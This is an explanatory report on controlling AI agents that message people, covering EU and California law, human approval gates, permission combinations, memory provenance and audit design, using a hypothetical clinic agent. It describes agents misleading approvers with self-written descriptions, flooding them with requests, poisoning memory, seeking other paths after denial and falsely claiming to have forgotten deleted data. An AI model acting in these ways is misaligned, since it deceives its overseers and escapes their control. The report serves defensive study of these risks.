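The EU's AI Act used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed this education rule, so companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Neither version covers the people an agent contacts, who would benefit most from understanding AI.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

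Law can limit a principal that has no wish to limit itself. *Article 5* of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, but only when several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
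- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that distort people's behaviour harmfully by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both clauses apply only to distortion that goes beyond what the European Commission's guidelines call "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A violation can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

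The harm condition leaves much manipulation outside the ban. Article 5 probably wouldn't apply if the clinic's agent invented a shortage of appointments to hurry a patient into a useful check-up. Companies also have to apply the test to a system before anyone knows how each person will react. A gate can't evaluate such conditions message by message.

The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 without changing the clause on manipulation. The amendment added bans concerning intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

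### California's rules for companion chatbots

California regulates companion chatbots more specifically, but its first law on them has no general rule against manipulation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version that would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, but the final law omits this ban.

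A second law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. From 1 July 2027, the default settings of a chatbot open to children must turn off memory of past conversations and push notifications, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone.

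Code can enforce all four defaults, because each concerns a memory, a notification or a length of time. For what the chatbot says, the law requires only that operators take "reasonable measures" to prevent it from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases as a way to maintain the relationship. The difference is sensible, since software can turn off a notification but can't reliably tell warm praise from excessive praise. The law also separates advice from profit to some extent by banning advertisements that target a child using personal information from the conversation, though advertisements may still reflect an interest in a product that the child expressed during the session.

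Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of the law and $15,000 for an intentional one. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so those duties appear to end six months before the new defaults begin. The definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations, so neither law would cover the clinic's agent.

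### What AI companies' policies cover

AI companies' own policies also apply to conversations with adults, though they vary by company. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, committing itself to test for models that could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic instructs its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning.

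Companies can revise these policies whenever they like, and how they enforce them depends on the kind of rule. OpenAI can revoke a customer's access by closing their account if they break its restrictions on campaigning. Anthropic's instruction works mainly through training, so it makes manipulation less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to manipulate. If a clinic ran an open model on its own computers, no company could cut off its access by closing an account.

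## What an agent can reach through people, other agents and combined permissions

A clinic's reminder agent doesn't have permission to change a patient's phone number, but it can message a receptionist who has that permission. If it tells her that patient 1187 has a new number and she updates the record, the agent has caused a change it couldn't make itself. A list of the agent's permissions therefore understates its authority, which includes what it can get people to do.

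How much authority the agent gains this way depends on how often the receptionist agrees and how many times the agent may ask. If she wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, each independently of the others, the chance that she approves at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real requests aren't independent, since she may grow suspicious or tired, but an agent that can keep asking has more authority than one that can ask only once.

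### The approver as a confused deputy

The receptionist can become a confused deputy, much as Hardy's compiler did. She has authority over patient records, and the agent, which has none, tells her which record to change. Anyone who can influence the agent's text may then reach the records through them.

The comparison is imperfect because the receptionist is a person. The compiler applied its licence to whatever file name it received, but a receptionist can ring the patient, notice that a request is odd, or refuse it. She owes patients confidentiality whatever the agent asks, and she has interests of her own, such as clearing the queue before she goes home. If she understands a request and grants it for good reasons, nobody has confused her, because the clinic employs her to make that judgement.

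The remedy is different too. Hardy's users could pass the compiler a capability, but an agent that asks for access it lacks has none to pass. The receptionist must therefore decide from information, much of which may come from the agent. A designer also can't inspect her future decisions the way they can inspect a caretaker's code. As with the model, a cautious designer would assume she might do anything her permissions allow, unless there is evidence that people in her position check carefully.

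### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands were probably harmless. In a controlled test, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

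An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making that classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. The decline over a session is still consistent with fatigue.

People did better than in Anthropic's test in a study with fewer and plainer questions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The plainer wording and shorter session may explain the better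 result, but the people and tasks also differed from those in Anthropic's test.

Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study began by setting standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 81.4% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about under those rules. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. They still reported about as much control as the others did.

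Some users stop reviewing what their agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a clinic widened its agent's permissions because a receptionist had approved thirty requests in a row, it might be mistaking the receptionist's fatigue for trust.

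### Designing the approval request

Because approvers have limited attention, the request has to make a bad action easy to spot. The gate should write the request, since an agent that writes its own can mislead the approver. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to another address and describes everything except the copy. The gate has the full call, so it can list both recipients. When 15 language models acted as approvers, all of them accepted the email when given the agent's description and refused it when given the gate's.

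Having the gate write the request cut the success rate of misleading descriptions from 54% to 3% in Kodathala and colleagues' tests with simulated human approvers. The simulated approvers always compared the request with the task, which a real person, such as a tired receptionist, may not do.

The gate must also run exactly the action it displayed. In four of the eight agent toolkits where Kodathala and colleagues could check this, the action could change after approval. European payment rules address the same problem by tying a payer's authentication code to the amount and payee shown on the screen, so changing either invalidates the code.

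An exact description of one action can still omit the effect that matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and only the file's history reveals the violation. In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four kinds of request:

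| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Even with the best design, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. At the clinic, a request of this kind might read: "Change the number for patient 1187. Source: an email from an unknown address. Effect: all her appointment texts will go to the new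 number."

The receptionist also needs choices besides yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let people edit an action before approving it. If the agent asks to text everyone who missed a visit this month, the gate could let the receptionist approve one message to one patient instead. Narrower options matter because an agent may ask for far more than it needs. The coding assistant in the warden study, for example, requested a user's whole home directory. A refusal should cover the purpose of a request as well as the particular action, because *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial.

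The gate should limit how often the agent can ask for approval. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven toolkits, and none of them limited floods of requests within a run. Their own gateway does, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated human approver.

For consequential grants, such as permission to text every patient, the clinic can require a second approver or a delay. A second approver who reads the same screen may add little. If two approvers each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. The second approver should therefore check something else, such as by calling the patient's old number. A delay helps only if someone can object during it, so the clinic could text the old number about the change and wait a day before making it. None of these experiments tested a second approver or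 a delay.

### Permissions that are harmful only together

A reviewer who approves each permission separately can miss what they allow in combination. Suppose a clinic that sells private health checks lets an agent remember that a patient's husband has died, so that nobody asks for him by mistake. The clinic also lets the agent contact patients on a timer and gives it the goal of selling health checks. Each decision has an ordinary purpose, but together they let the agent write to the widow on the anniversary of her husband's death and suggest that she have her heart checked.

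Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the problem in mathematical form. A system starts with a set *A* of things it can do, such as searching a database. (Spera calls these capabilities, but they are functions, not unforgeable references.) Rules state which of them combine to make something else possible. The closure cl(*A*) is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If *F* is the set of forbidden results, *A* is safe when

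cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅.

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined. The proof needs only one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce a forbidden result *f*. A system with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ can't reach *f*, but a system with both can, since cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}. This can't happen if every rule has a single precondition, because anything the combined system can reach could then already be reached by one of the two separate systems.

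The mathematics is simple and, as Spera acknowledges, familiar from logic, but it shows that approving agents one at a time can't guarantee that a group of them is safe. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled functions include a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that would become safe if any one function were removed.

The result assumes that someone has written down all the rules, that a system keeps every function it gains, and that agents in a group pool everything. Barriers between agents and permissions that expire break the last two assumptions, so the method may reject safe arrangements. A missing rule is more serious because it can make an unsafe arrangement look safe. Of 900 recorded tool sequences from two benchmarks, 42.6% contained a dependency that required several preconditions together. This suggests such dependencies are common, but it does not show that they are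 often harmful.

Two of the paper's other claims are wrong. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would probably rule out a fast method. But a computer can decide this quickly by computing the closure of the whole set, then of the set without each member in turn. Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, because a system may have exponentially many. Spera also claims that each added function brings diminishing gains, but the paper's own counterexample contradicts this. Adding *u*₂ to an empty system gains one item, while adding it to a system that has *u*₁ gains two. A small permission can therefore matter more when an agent already has many others.

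For the widow, the rule would be that the memory, the timer and the sales goal together produce the unwelcome message. This is a simplification, because the goal makes the message more likely but isn't necessary. An agent that can recall the death, start itself on a timer and write freely could send the same text without a sales goal. If she contacts the clinic first, the agent doesn't need the timer to exploit her grief. The clinic's best separation is to keep the memory away from any agent that sells.

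A gate can also block combinations while an agent runs. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a shield for cases where untrusted text, private data and an outgoing channel occur together. The shield cut the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18% across three benchmarks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes rules based on the session's history, such as barring an agent from sending messages outside the organisation after it has read confidential material. A clinic could block sales messages once its agent has recalled a bereavement. If the agent can save what it has read, the block has to carry over into later sessions.

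### Least autonomy

Spera's rules cover what a group could do by pooling its functions, but not which agents can influence each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) adds a graph of that influence. The theory addresses two things that ordinary permission reviews can miss: gatekeeping, where an agent can't open a record itself but can approve someone else's access, and composition, where an agent's reach depends on the agents it can influence.

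Two agents "meet" if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can message each other. Parisel treats a message channel as working in both directions, because an agent that only assigns tasks still reads the results. A meeting becomes an arrow in the graph if the actions available to the two agents are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between actions on two different resources is

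*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. (This *F* is unrelated to Spera's forbidden set.) In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering share only the Operations division, at depth 1. With *F* = 1.75, actions in the two departments are 1.75/8, or about 0.22, apart.

An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. A system satisfies least autonomy when:

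- no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a set budget;
- the organisation has explicitly allowed every arrow;
- no agent can influence an agent whose access it approves, or one that approves its own access;
- no path of influence connects domains that policy keeps apart.

In one of Parisel's cases, a requesting agent writes the evidence that a deciding agent reads before releasing something to it. Both agents stay within the budget and the organisation has allowed the connection between them, but the design fails because the requester can influence its own approval. The clinic's agent is in the same position when it tries to persuade the receptionist, although Parisel's theory covers agents, not people.

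The method is meant for screening. A path in the graph means influence is possible, not that it will happen, and the organisation has to describe its resources, approvals and boundaries correctly. Parisel gives a worked example but no trial on a real system. Distance measures organisational separation rather than harm, so reading a record and deleting it are at distance zero. In a small clinic where everyone belongs to one unit, a threshold chosen for a large company could hide every arrow. The clinic should set it to zero, which turns every meeting into an arrow.

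### Persuasive text and other agents

An arrow between two agents matters only if text from one can change what the other does. Prompt injection does this with instructions. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent on one subject changes how it later does an unrelated task, a subtler effect they call persuasion propagation. They asked an agent for its view on a topic such as university tenure, gave it an argument for the opposite view, and asked it to commit to that view. The agent then wrote code or researched a subject such as how to quit smoking. In other runs, the agent had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns or went straight to the task.

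| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Web domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding time | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |
| Size of code revisions | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Agents behaved much the same after a persuasive conversation as after none, but a neutral conversation produced unusual results. Web research took 56% longer and covered 16.3% more domains after persuasion than after neutral conversation, while coding took half as long and involved larger revisions. Agents that changed their stated view behaved much like those that didn't, and agents that were easier to persuade did not show reliably larger changes in behaviour.

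The experiments are good evidence that earlier conversation can affect an agent's later work, but weak evidence that persuasion causes the effect. The main runs used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, on five tasks of each kind. The arguments were unrelated to the tasks, so the results don't establish whether one agent can persuade another to take a particular action. A cautious designer would assume that free text from one agent could trigger anything the receiving agent can do.

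### A reachability graph for the clinic

The same kind of graph can include people. This example, which nobody has tested, adds a receptionist and a billing agent to the clinic's reminder agent and follows seven effects:

| Who | Direct permissions |
|---|---|
| Reminder agent | Text tomorrow's patients |
| Receptionist | Change a phone number; cancel an appointment; allow texts to other patients; see the reason for a visit |
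| Billing agent | Charge a fee for a missed appointment; send a payment demand |

The reminder agent can send free text to the receptionist and write in a notes field that the billing agent reads. The receptionist can give the billing agent instructions.

The reminder agent has direct permission for one effect, but in the worst case it can reach all seven. If it writes "did not attend" in the notes, the billing agent may charge a patient who attended. If it tells the receptionist that a patient wants to cancel, the patient may lose her appointment. It may also learn the reason for a visit from the receptionist's reply.

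| Link removed | Effects the reminder agent can still reach |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Reminder agent to billing agent | 7 |
| Receptionist to billing agent | 7 |
| Reminder agent to receptionist | 3 |
| Both links from the reminder agent | 1 |

Removing only the notes field eliminates no effects, because the reminder agent can still reach the billing agent through the receptionist. Cutting the reminder agent's link to the receptionist helps most, eliminating four effects, but this depends on the billing agent being unable to write to her. If it could, the reminder agent could still reach her through the billing agent, and no single cut would eliminate any effects.

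The clinic can narrow the reminder agent's link to the receptionist but can't cut it, because the agent has to report new phone numbers and alert staff to patients in distress. The agent could report a number on a form with no free text, and staff would check it with the patient. For a distress alert, code could forward the patient's own message. The billing agent could get attendance records from the booking system instead of reading the notes. With these changes, the reminder agent could still text tomorrow's patients, and it could still get a wrong phone number into the records if the staff's check failed. It couldn't cause the other five effects, provided the graph includes every link.

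## Auditing memory, outreach and persuasion

Designers may miss some links when they graph what an agent can reach, so an audit compares the design with what the agent has done. For each social power, an auditor should be able to find out who granted it and why, when the agent used it, which uses the gate blocked, and what happened to the person concerned.

| Question | Memory | Outreach | Persuasion |
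|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted it? | Whoever approved the field | The clinic and the patient | Whoever wrote the agent's goal and prompt |
| For what? | The field's listed purpose | One appointment | The outcome the agent may argue for |
| When did the agent use it? | Every write and recall | Every message | Every conversation, with the prompt version |
| What did the gate refuse? | Blocked writes and recalls | Blocked messages | Blocked wording or topics |
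| What happened to the person? | Who learned the item, and whether she could correct it | Whether she replied, refused or complained | What she decided, and whether she regretted it |

Auditors can answer nearly all of these questions about memory and outreach from ordinary records, but they need an experiment to tell whether the agent's persuasion changed someone's decision.

### Records that software can check

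Each time the clinic's agent tries to send a text, the outbound gate can record the patient's identifier, the contact grant, the time, the decision and the reason for it. If the agent uses templates, the record needs only the template's number to show what the message said. Every night, a short program can check that each sent message had a live grant, went out at an allowed hour, was within the limit on the number of messages, and did not follow a refusal from the patient. The memory service can similarly record who supplied each item and which task read it.

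Such a log covers only what passes through the gate. To find messages that took another route, the auditor can compare the log with the phone company's bill. If the gate logged 80 texts and the company charged for 83, and long texts billed as two don't explain the difference, some program may have a second way to send texts.

The rules change over time, so each record should identify the version in force. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a signed receipt for every decision, whether the gate permits an action, denies it or sends it for review. An outside auditor can fetch the permission and policy versions listed on the receipt, rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same. Kaul, Lan and Gupta have not yet published test results. A matching result would show that the gate applied its rules, but the rules could still be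 bad.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a signature can prove whose key authorised a task, but not that the key's owner intended what the agent later did.

### Horton: responsibility for shared access

Sharing access among agents makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an action. An object capability works for whoever holds it, so a record of its use doesn't identify the user. Access control lists are better for this because each request is made under somebody's name. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) presents Horton, a protocol that adds names to capabilities.

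The aim is to combine limits set in advance with the ability to respond to misuse afterwards, as a wiki does. Strangers may edit its pages but not its history, so an administrator can restore a vandalised page and suspend the vandal.

Suppose the clinic allows its reminder agent to share a patient's contact object with a survey agent. With Horton, the agents share access in four steps:

1. The reminder agent asks the outbound channel for a new reference for the survey agent.
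2. The channel creates the reference, labels it with the survey agent's identity, and seals it so that only the survey agent can open it.
3. The reminder agent passes on the sealed reference, which it can't use itself.
4. The survey agent opens the reference, confirms that it came from the channel, and labels its own end with the channel's identity.

The channel now logs the survey agent as responsible for its requests, and the survey agent logs the channel as responsible for delivering them. If the survey agent misbehaves, the clinic can cut it off without interrupting reminders. The seal stops the reminder agent from sending texts in the survey agent's name, and the check on opening stops it from handing over a fake reference that the channel would be blamed for.

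Horton can't force an agent to share access this way. The reminder agent could still forward requests, but it would then be responsible for them. Identity is a bigger problem. Miller, Donnelley and Karp warn that Bob may be a pseudonym for Alice, so Carol should blame him separately only once she knows he is independent. An AI agent can start another under a new name in seconds, so the clinic should also name a staff member responsible for each agent. In a 2026 industry survey cited by *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

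### MemLineage: where a memory came from

Similarly, a signature on a memory can prove that the agent wrote a note, but not that a stranger's email led the agent to write it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds a record of how each entry was derived. Each entry contains its writer, the time, a trust level, and a list of the earlier entries that were in the model's context, each with a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new one. The writer signs the whole entry, and a fingerprint of it goes into an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log with the reason, so nobody can remove a record unnoticed.

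Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for material from outside. A new entry *c* takes the worst level among the parents *p* whose weight *w* exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(*c*) = max{trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ}.

Suppose the agent writes a note about a patient's new phone number. An outside email influenced the note with weight 0.9, and the patient's own record with weight 0.4. If τ is 0.3, both parents count, so the note takes the email's level of 3 and the gate blocks the agent from texting that number.

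Ouyang and Hou scripted three kinds of attack on memory, and all three succeeded against an agent with no defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose writer had no registered key, while MemLineage stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking attacks on a live model that they had set up to trust text from its tools. All six succeeded with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage. These are small tests with fixed attacks, but they clearly show that adding the derivation record can stop attacks that signatures alone miss.

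The design has a weak default because it trusts any entry with no parent above the threshold. Suppose an outside text is rewritten several times, and its measured influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% each time. By the fifth note it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, that note loses its warning and becomes trusted, so Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.1 or less for chains of this length. An attack also gets through if the agent saves a note without listing its parents, so an auditor should count the entries with no listed parents and find out why they have none.

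### Tests to run

Records cover only situations that have already come up, so the auditor also needs to create some. This list for the clinic is an illustration:

| Test | What the auditor does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Send after a refusal | Replies "stop" from a test patient's phone, then asks the agent to text her by every available route | No text arrives, and the gate logs the refusal |
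| Recall after deletion | Gives the agent an invented secret, lets it write summaries, deletes the secret and asks for it in a new session | The secret doesn't appear, and the surviving records don't reveal it |
| Contact outside permitted hours | Tries to send at 18:59 and 19:01, and again on the day the clocks change | Only the 18:59 texts go out |
| Too many messages | Starts three sends at the same moment | Two texts arrive |
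| Expired grant | Tries to send a reminder after the appointment has begun | No text arrives |

Each test needs a counterpart that checks whether the agent can complete a similar but legitimate task, because an agent whose messaging is broken would pass any test that only checks for forbidden texts. The clinic should repeat the tests after every update to the model or the software around it.

Whether an agent can still recall deleted information is the hardest of these to judge. The agent's own assurance that it has forgotten is not evidence. Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that language models failed to delete information even when they claimed to have forgotten it.

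*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can still reveal an invented secret after the original record is deleted. The agents saw the secret and summarised it before the deletion, while matching control agents never saw it. Asked one direct question, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B revealed the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar wording. The control agents never revealed it, which rules out guessing. The high rate is unsurprising because the summaries were word-for-word copies. Removing every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced the rate to zero. In another test, only the secret's parts and the rule for joining them remained, and three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

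Poor scoring can hide a failure. In one set-up, two models scored zero because the scoring program checked the wrong field for the answer, although the secret appeared in 77 of one model's 104 replies and 78 of the other's. An auditor should search the raw text.

An agent may also fail to answer a question about a deleted secret only because its search missed the relevant records. *MemCut* therefore tests each deleted secret twice, once using the agent's own search and once giving the model the surviving related records directly. In one memory design that stored each conversation turn separately, agents answered 8% to 11% of questions about deleted secrets using their own search, but 41% to 46% when given the surviving records. A differently worded question or a better search tool might expose those secrets later.

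### Why a transcript does not settle the matter

A complete transcript shows what the agent argued but not what the patient would have decided without the agent. If she writes "All right, I'll come", she may have been planning to come anyway. The transcript also doesn't show what the agent left out, such as tomorrow's walk-in session. Some unfair choices are visible only when many patients' transcripts are compared, for instance if the most anxious patients keep getting the sternest reminder.

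Counting manipulative phrases in the transcript doesn't solve this, because how often a model uses them is a poor guide to how effectively it manipulates people. Transcripts are still worth checking for lies and threats, which are wrong whether or not they work.

### Outcome audits

To measure what the agent changes, the clinic needs a comparable group of patients who didn't talk to it. The clinic can randomly assign patients to the agent or to a neutral information page with the same facts, and send everyone a plain reminder so that nobody loses care. It then compares how many patients in each group attend, rebook, buy an optional check or complain. A few weeks later, somebody other than the agent asks both groups whether they regret their decision. Patients who ignore the agent should stay in its group for the analysis, because those who choose to talk to it may differ from those who don't.

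Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues could not measure the agent's whole effect because they compared the agent with one-sided cards rather than a neutral page. They also recorded people's choices right after the conversation, which was too early to detect any regret.

A shift in decisions doesn't prove harm, because the agent may have answered a question that the page didn't. If regret or complaints also rise, pressure becomes a more likely explanation. But low regret doesn't rule out manipulation, since people may never notice it.

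Early results can also mislead. In a randomised study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), users' mood was 2.5 percentage points better with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided it. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and the users' psychosocial health did not improve. An audit that ended after one conversation would have recorded only the better mood. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is a better model for auditing companion agents. It compared chatting with the companion app Replika to playing word games, and surveyed participants again four weeks after their final interview.

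Long follow-up studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and only 439 of them (37%) completed a second survey about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction depends on assumptions about the people who left. If those who most regret using an agent are the least likely to answer, an audit will underestimate regret.

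### How many people an outcome audit needs

Suppose 50% of people who read the neutral page choose some option, and the auditor wants to know whether the agent changes that share. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no shift. With shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the two groups, the number needed in each is approximately

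*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For a shift from 50% to 52%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800. With 40 appointments a day, the clinic could add 20 conversations to each group daily.

| Shift to detect | Conversations per group | Working days at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 490 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 78 |
| 10 points | 385 | 20 |

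The formula treats every conversation as independent, so each should involve a different person, but the clinic has only 2,000 patients. With 1,000 in each group, it could reliably detect a shift of about 6 points but would probably miss a real shift of 2 points. Collecting enough data to detect 2 points would also take the clinic about two years, and a model update in that time could change the agent being tested. Ten similar clinics using the same model and prompt could collect the data in 49 working days. If only 37% of people answered a later survey on regret, the audit would have to start with about 26,500 people per group to end with 9,800.

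An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If the agent pushes the most anxious tenth of patients by 20 points and nobody else, the overall shift is 2 points. An audit of anxious patients alone would need fewer than 100 per group, but the clinic would first have to record who is anxious.

Detecting rare harms requires even larger samples. To detect a rise in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000, an audit needs about 23,500 people per group. If an audit finds no harm in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. A small clinic therefore can't show by experiment that its agent doesn't cause such harms. It can, however, investigate every serious complaint and withhold the agent's power to compose messages if the possible harm is bad enough.

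### When the log becomes a memory

Full logs of intimate conversations would recreate the memory that the clinic chose not to keep. For example, the agent might be barred from storing a patient's remark about her divorce while the audit log keeps it for five years. The agent must have no access to the logs, or it could recover memories that the clinic had deleted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is also a valuable target for thieves.

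Organisations face legal pressure both to keep records and to delete them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act calls for automatic event logs in high-risk systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep personal data. A reminder agent may not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks.

Records of grants, times and refusals can omit the text of conversations, which makes them safer to keep for a long time. They are still sensitive, since a list of people texted by a cancer clinic could reveal who its patients are. MemLineage's log holds only a fingerprint of each entry, so an operator could erase an entry's text and still prove that it existed and that somebody deleted it.

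There are three main ways to limit logs of the conversations themselves:

| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text after 30 days | A thief or curious employee can read only the last month | Regret and complaints may come later |
| Keep a random 1% of conversations | Reviewers can estimate how common a frequent problem is | Rare problems usually escape the sample |
| Give the only full copy to the user | The clinic holds no text to leak | Users lose copies, and the clinic learns only from those who come forward |

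Sampling often misses rare problems. If 20 conversations go badly, a 1% sample has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one of them.

If users hold their own logs, the clinic can keep a fingerprint of each transcript to confirm that nobody has altered it. The fingerprint should also cover a long random number stored with the user's copy. Otherwise someone could work out a short conversation by fingerprinting likely versions until one matched. A copy on a patient's phone can endanger her if she shares the phone with somebody she fears, so she should be able to decline it.

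A combination suits the clinic best, though nobody has tested one. The clinic could keep the records without text until the dispute period ends, keep transcripts of 1% of conversations for 30 days, and offer each patient a copy of her own conversation. If the clinic still has the transcript when a complaint arrives, it can keep that transcript until the case closes.

### Measuring the cost of a limit

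A gate that refused everything would have a perfect security record, so an audit also has to measure how much legitimate work a limit blocks. Kaul and colleagues define a gate's escape rate as the share of attempted violations that it lets through. An auditor can calculate this rate in a test, where the number of attempts is known, but not in ordinary use, where some violations leave no record.

A false denial occurs when the gate blocks a legitimate action. False denials are easy to miss because a patient who never receives a reminder may not know she should have had one. If the gate wrongly blocked 1% of the clinic's reminders, two patients a week would not get theirs. The auditor should therefore review a random sample of denials.

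Finer limits can reduce false denials. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, MemLineage allowed all four kinds of harmless task. A stricter setting, which blocked sensitive actions based on memories without parents, blocked one of the four. They also tested 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A rule that refused any sensitive action near untrusted text allowed none. A rule that checked the source of each argument allowed nine and still rejected every value the attacker had supplied.

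How the system responds after refusing a payment also affects whether the agent finishes the user's task. In the six live banking tasks, the agent completed only two of the users' tasks when the gate just denied the attacker's payment. Removing the untrusted text and asking the agent to try again raised this to four, but the gate blocked 31 calls because the agent kept repeating the payment. Replacing the attacker's account details with those from a trusted bill also resulted in four completed tasks, with only four blocked calls.

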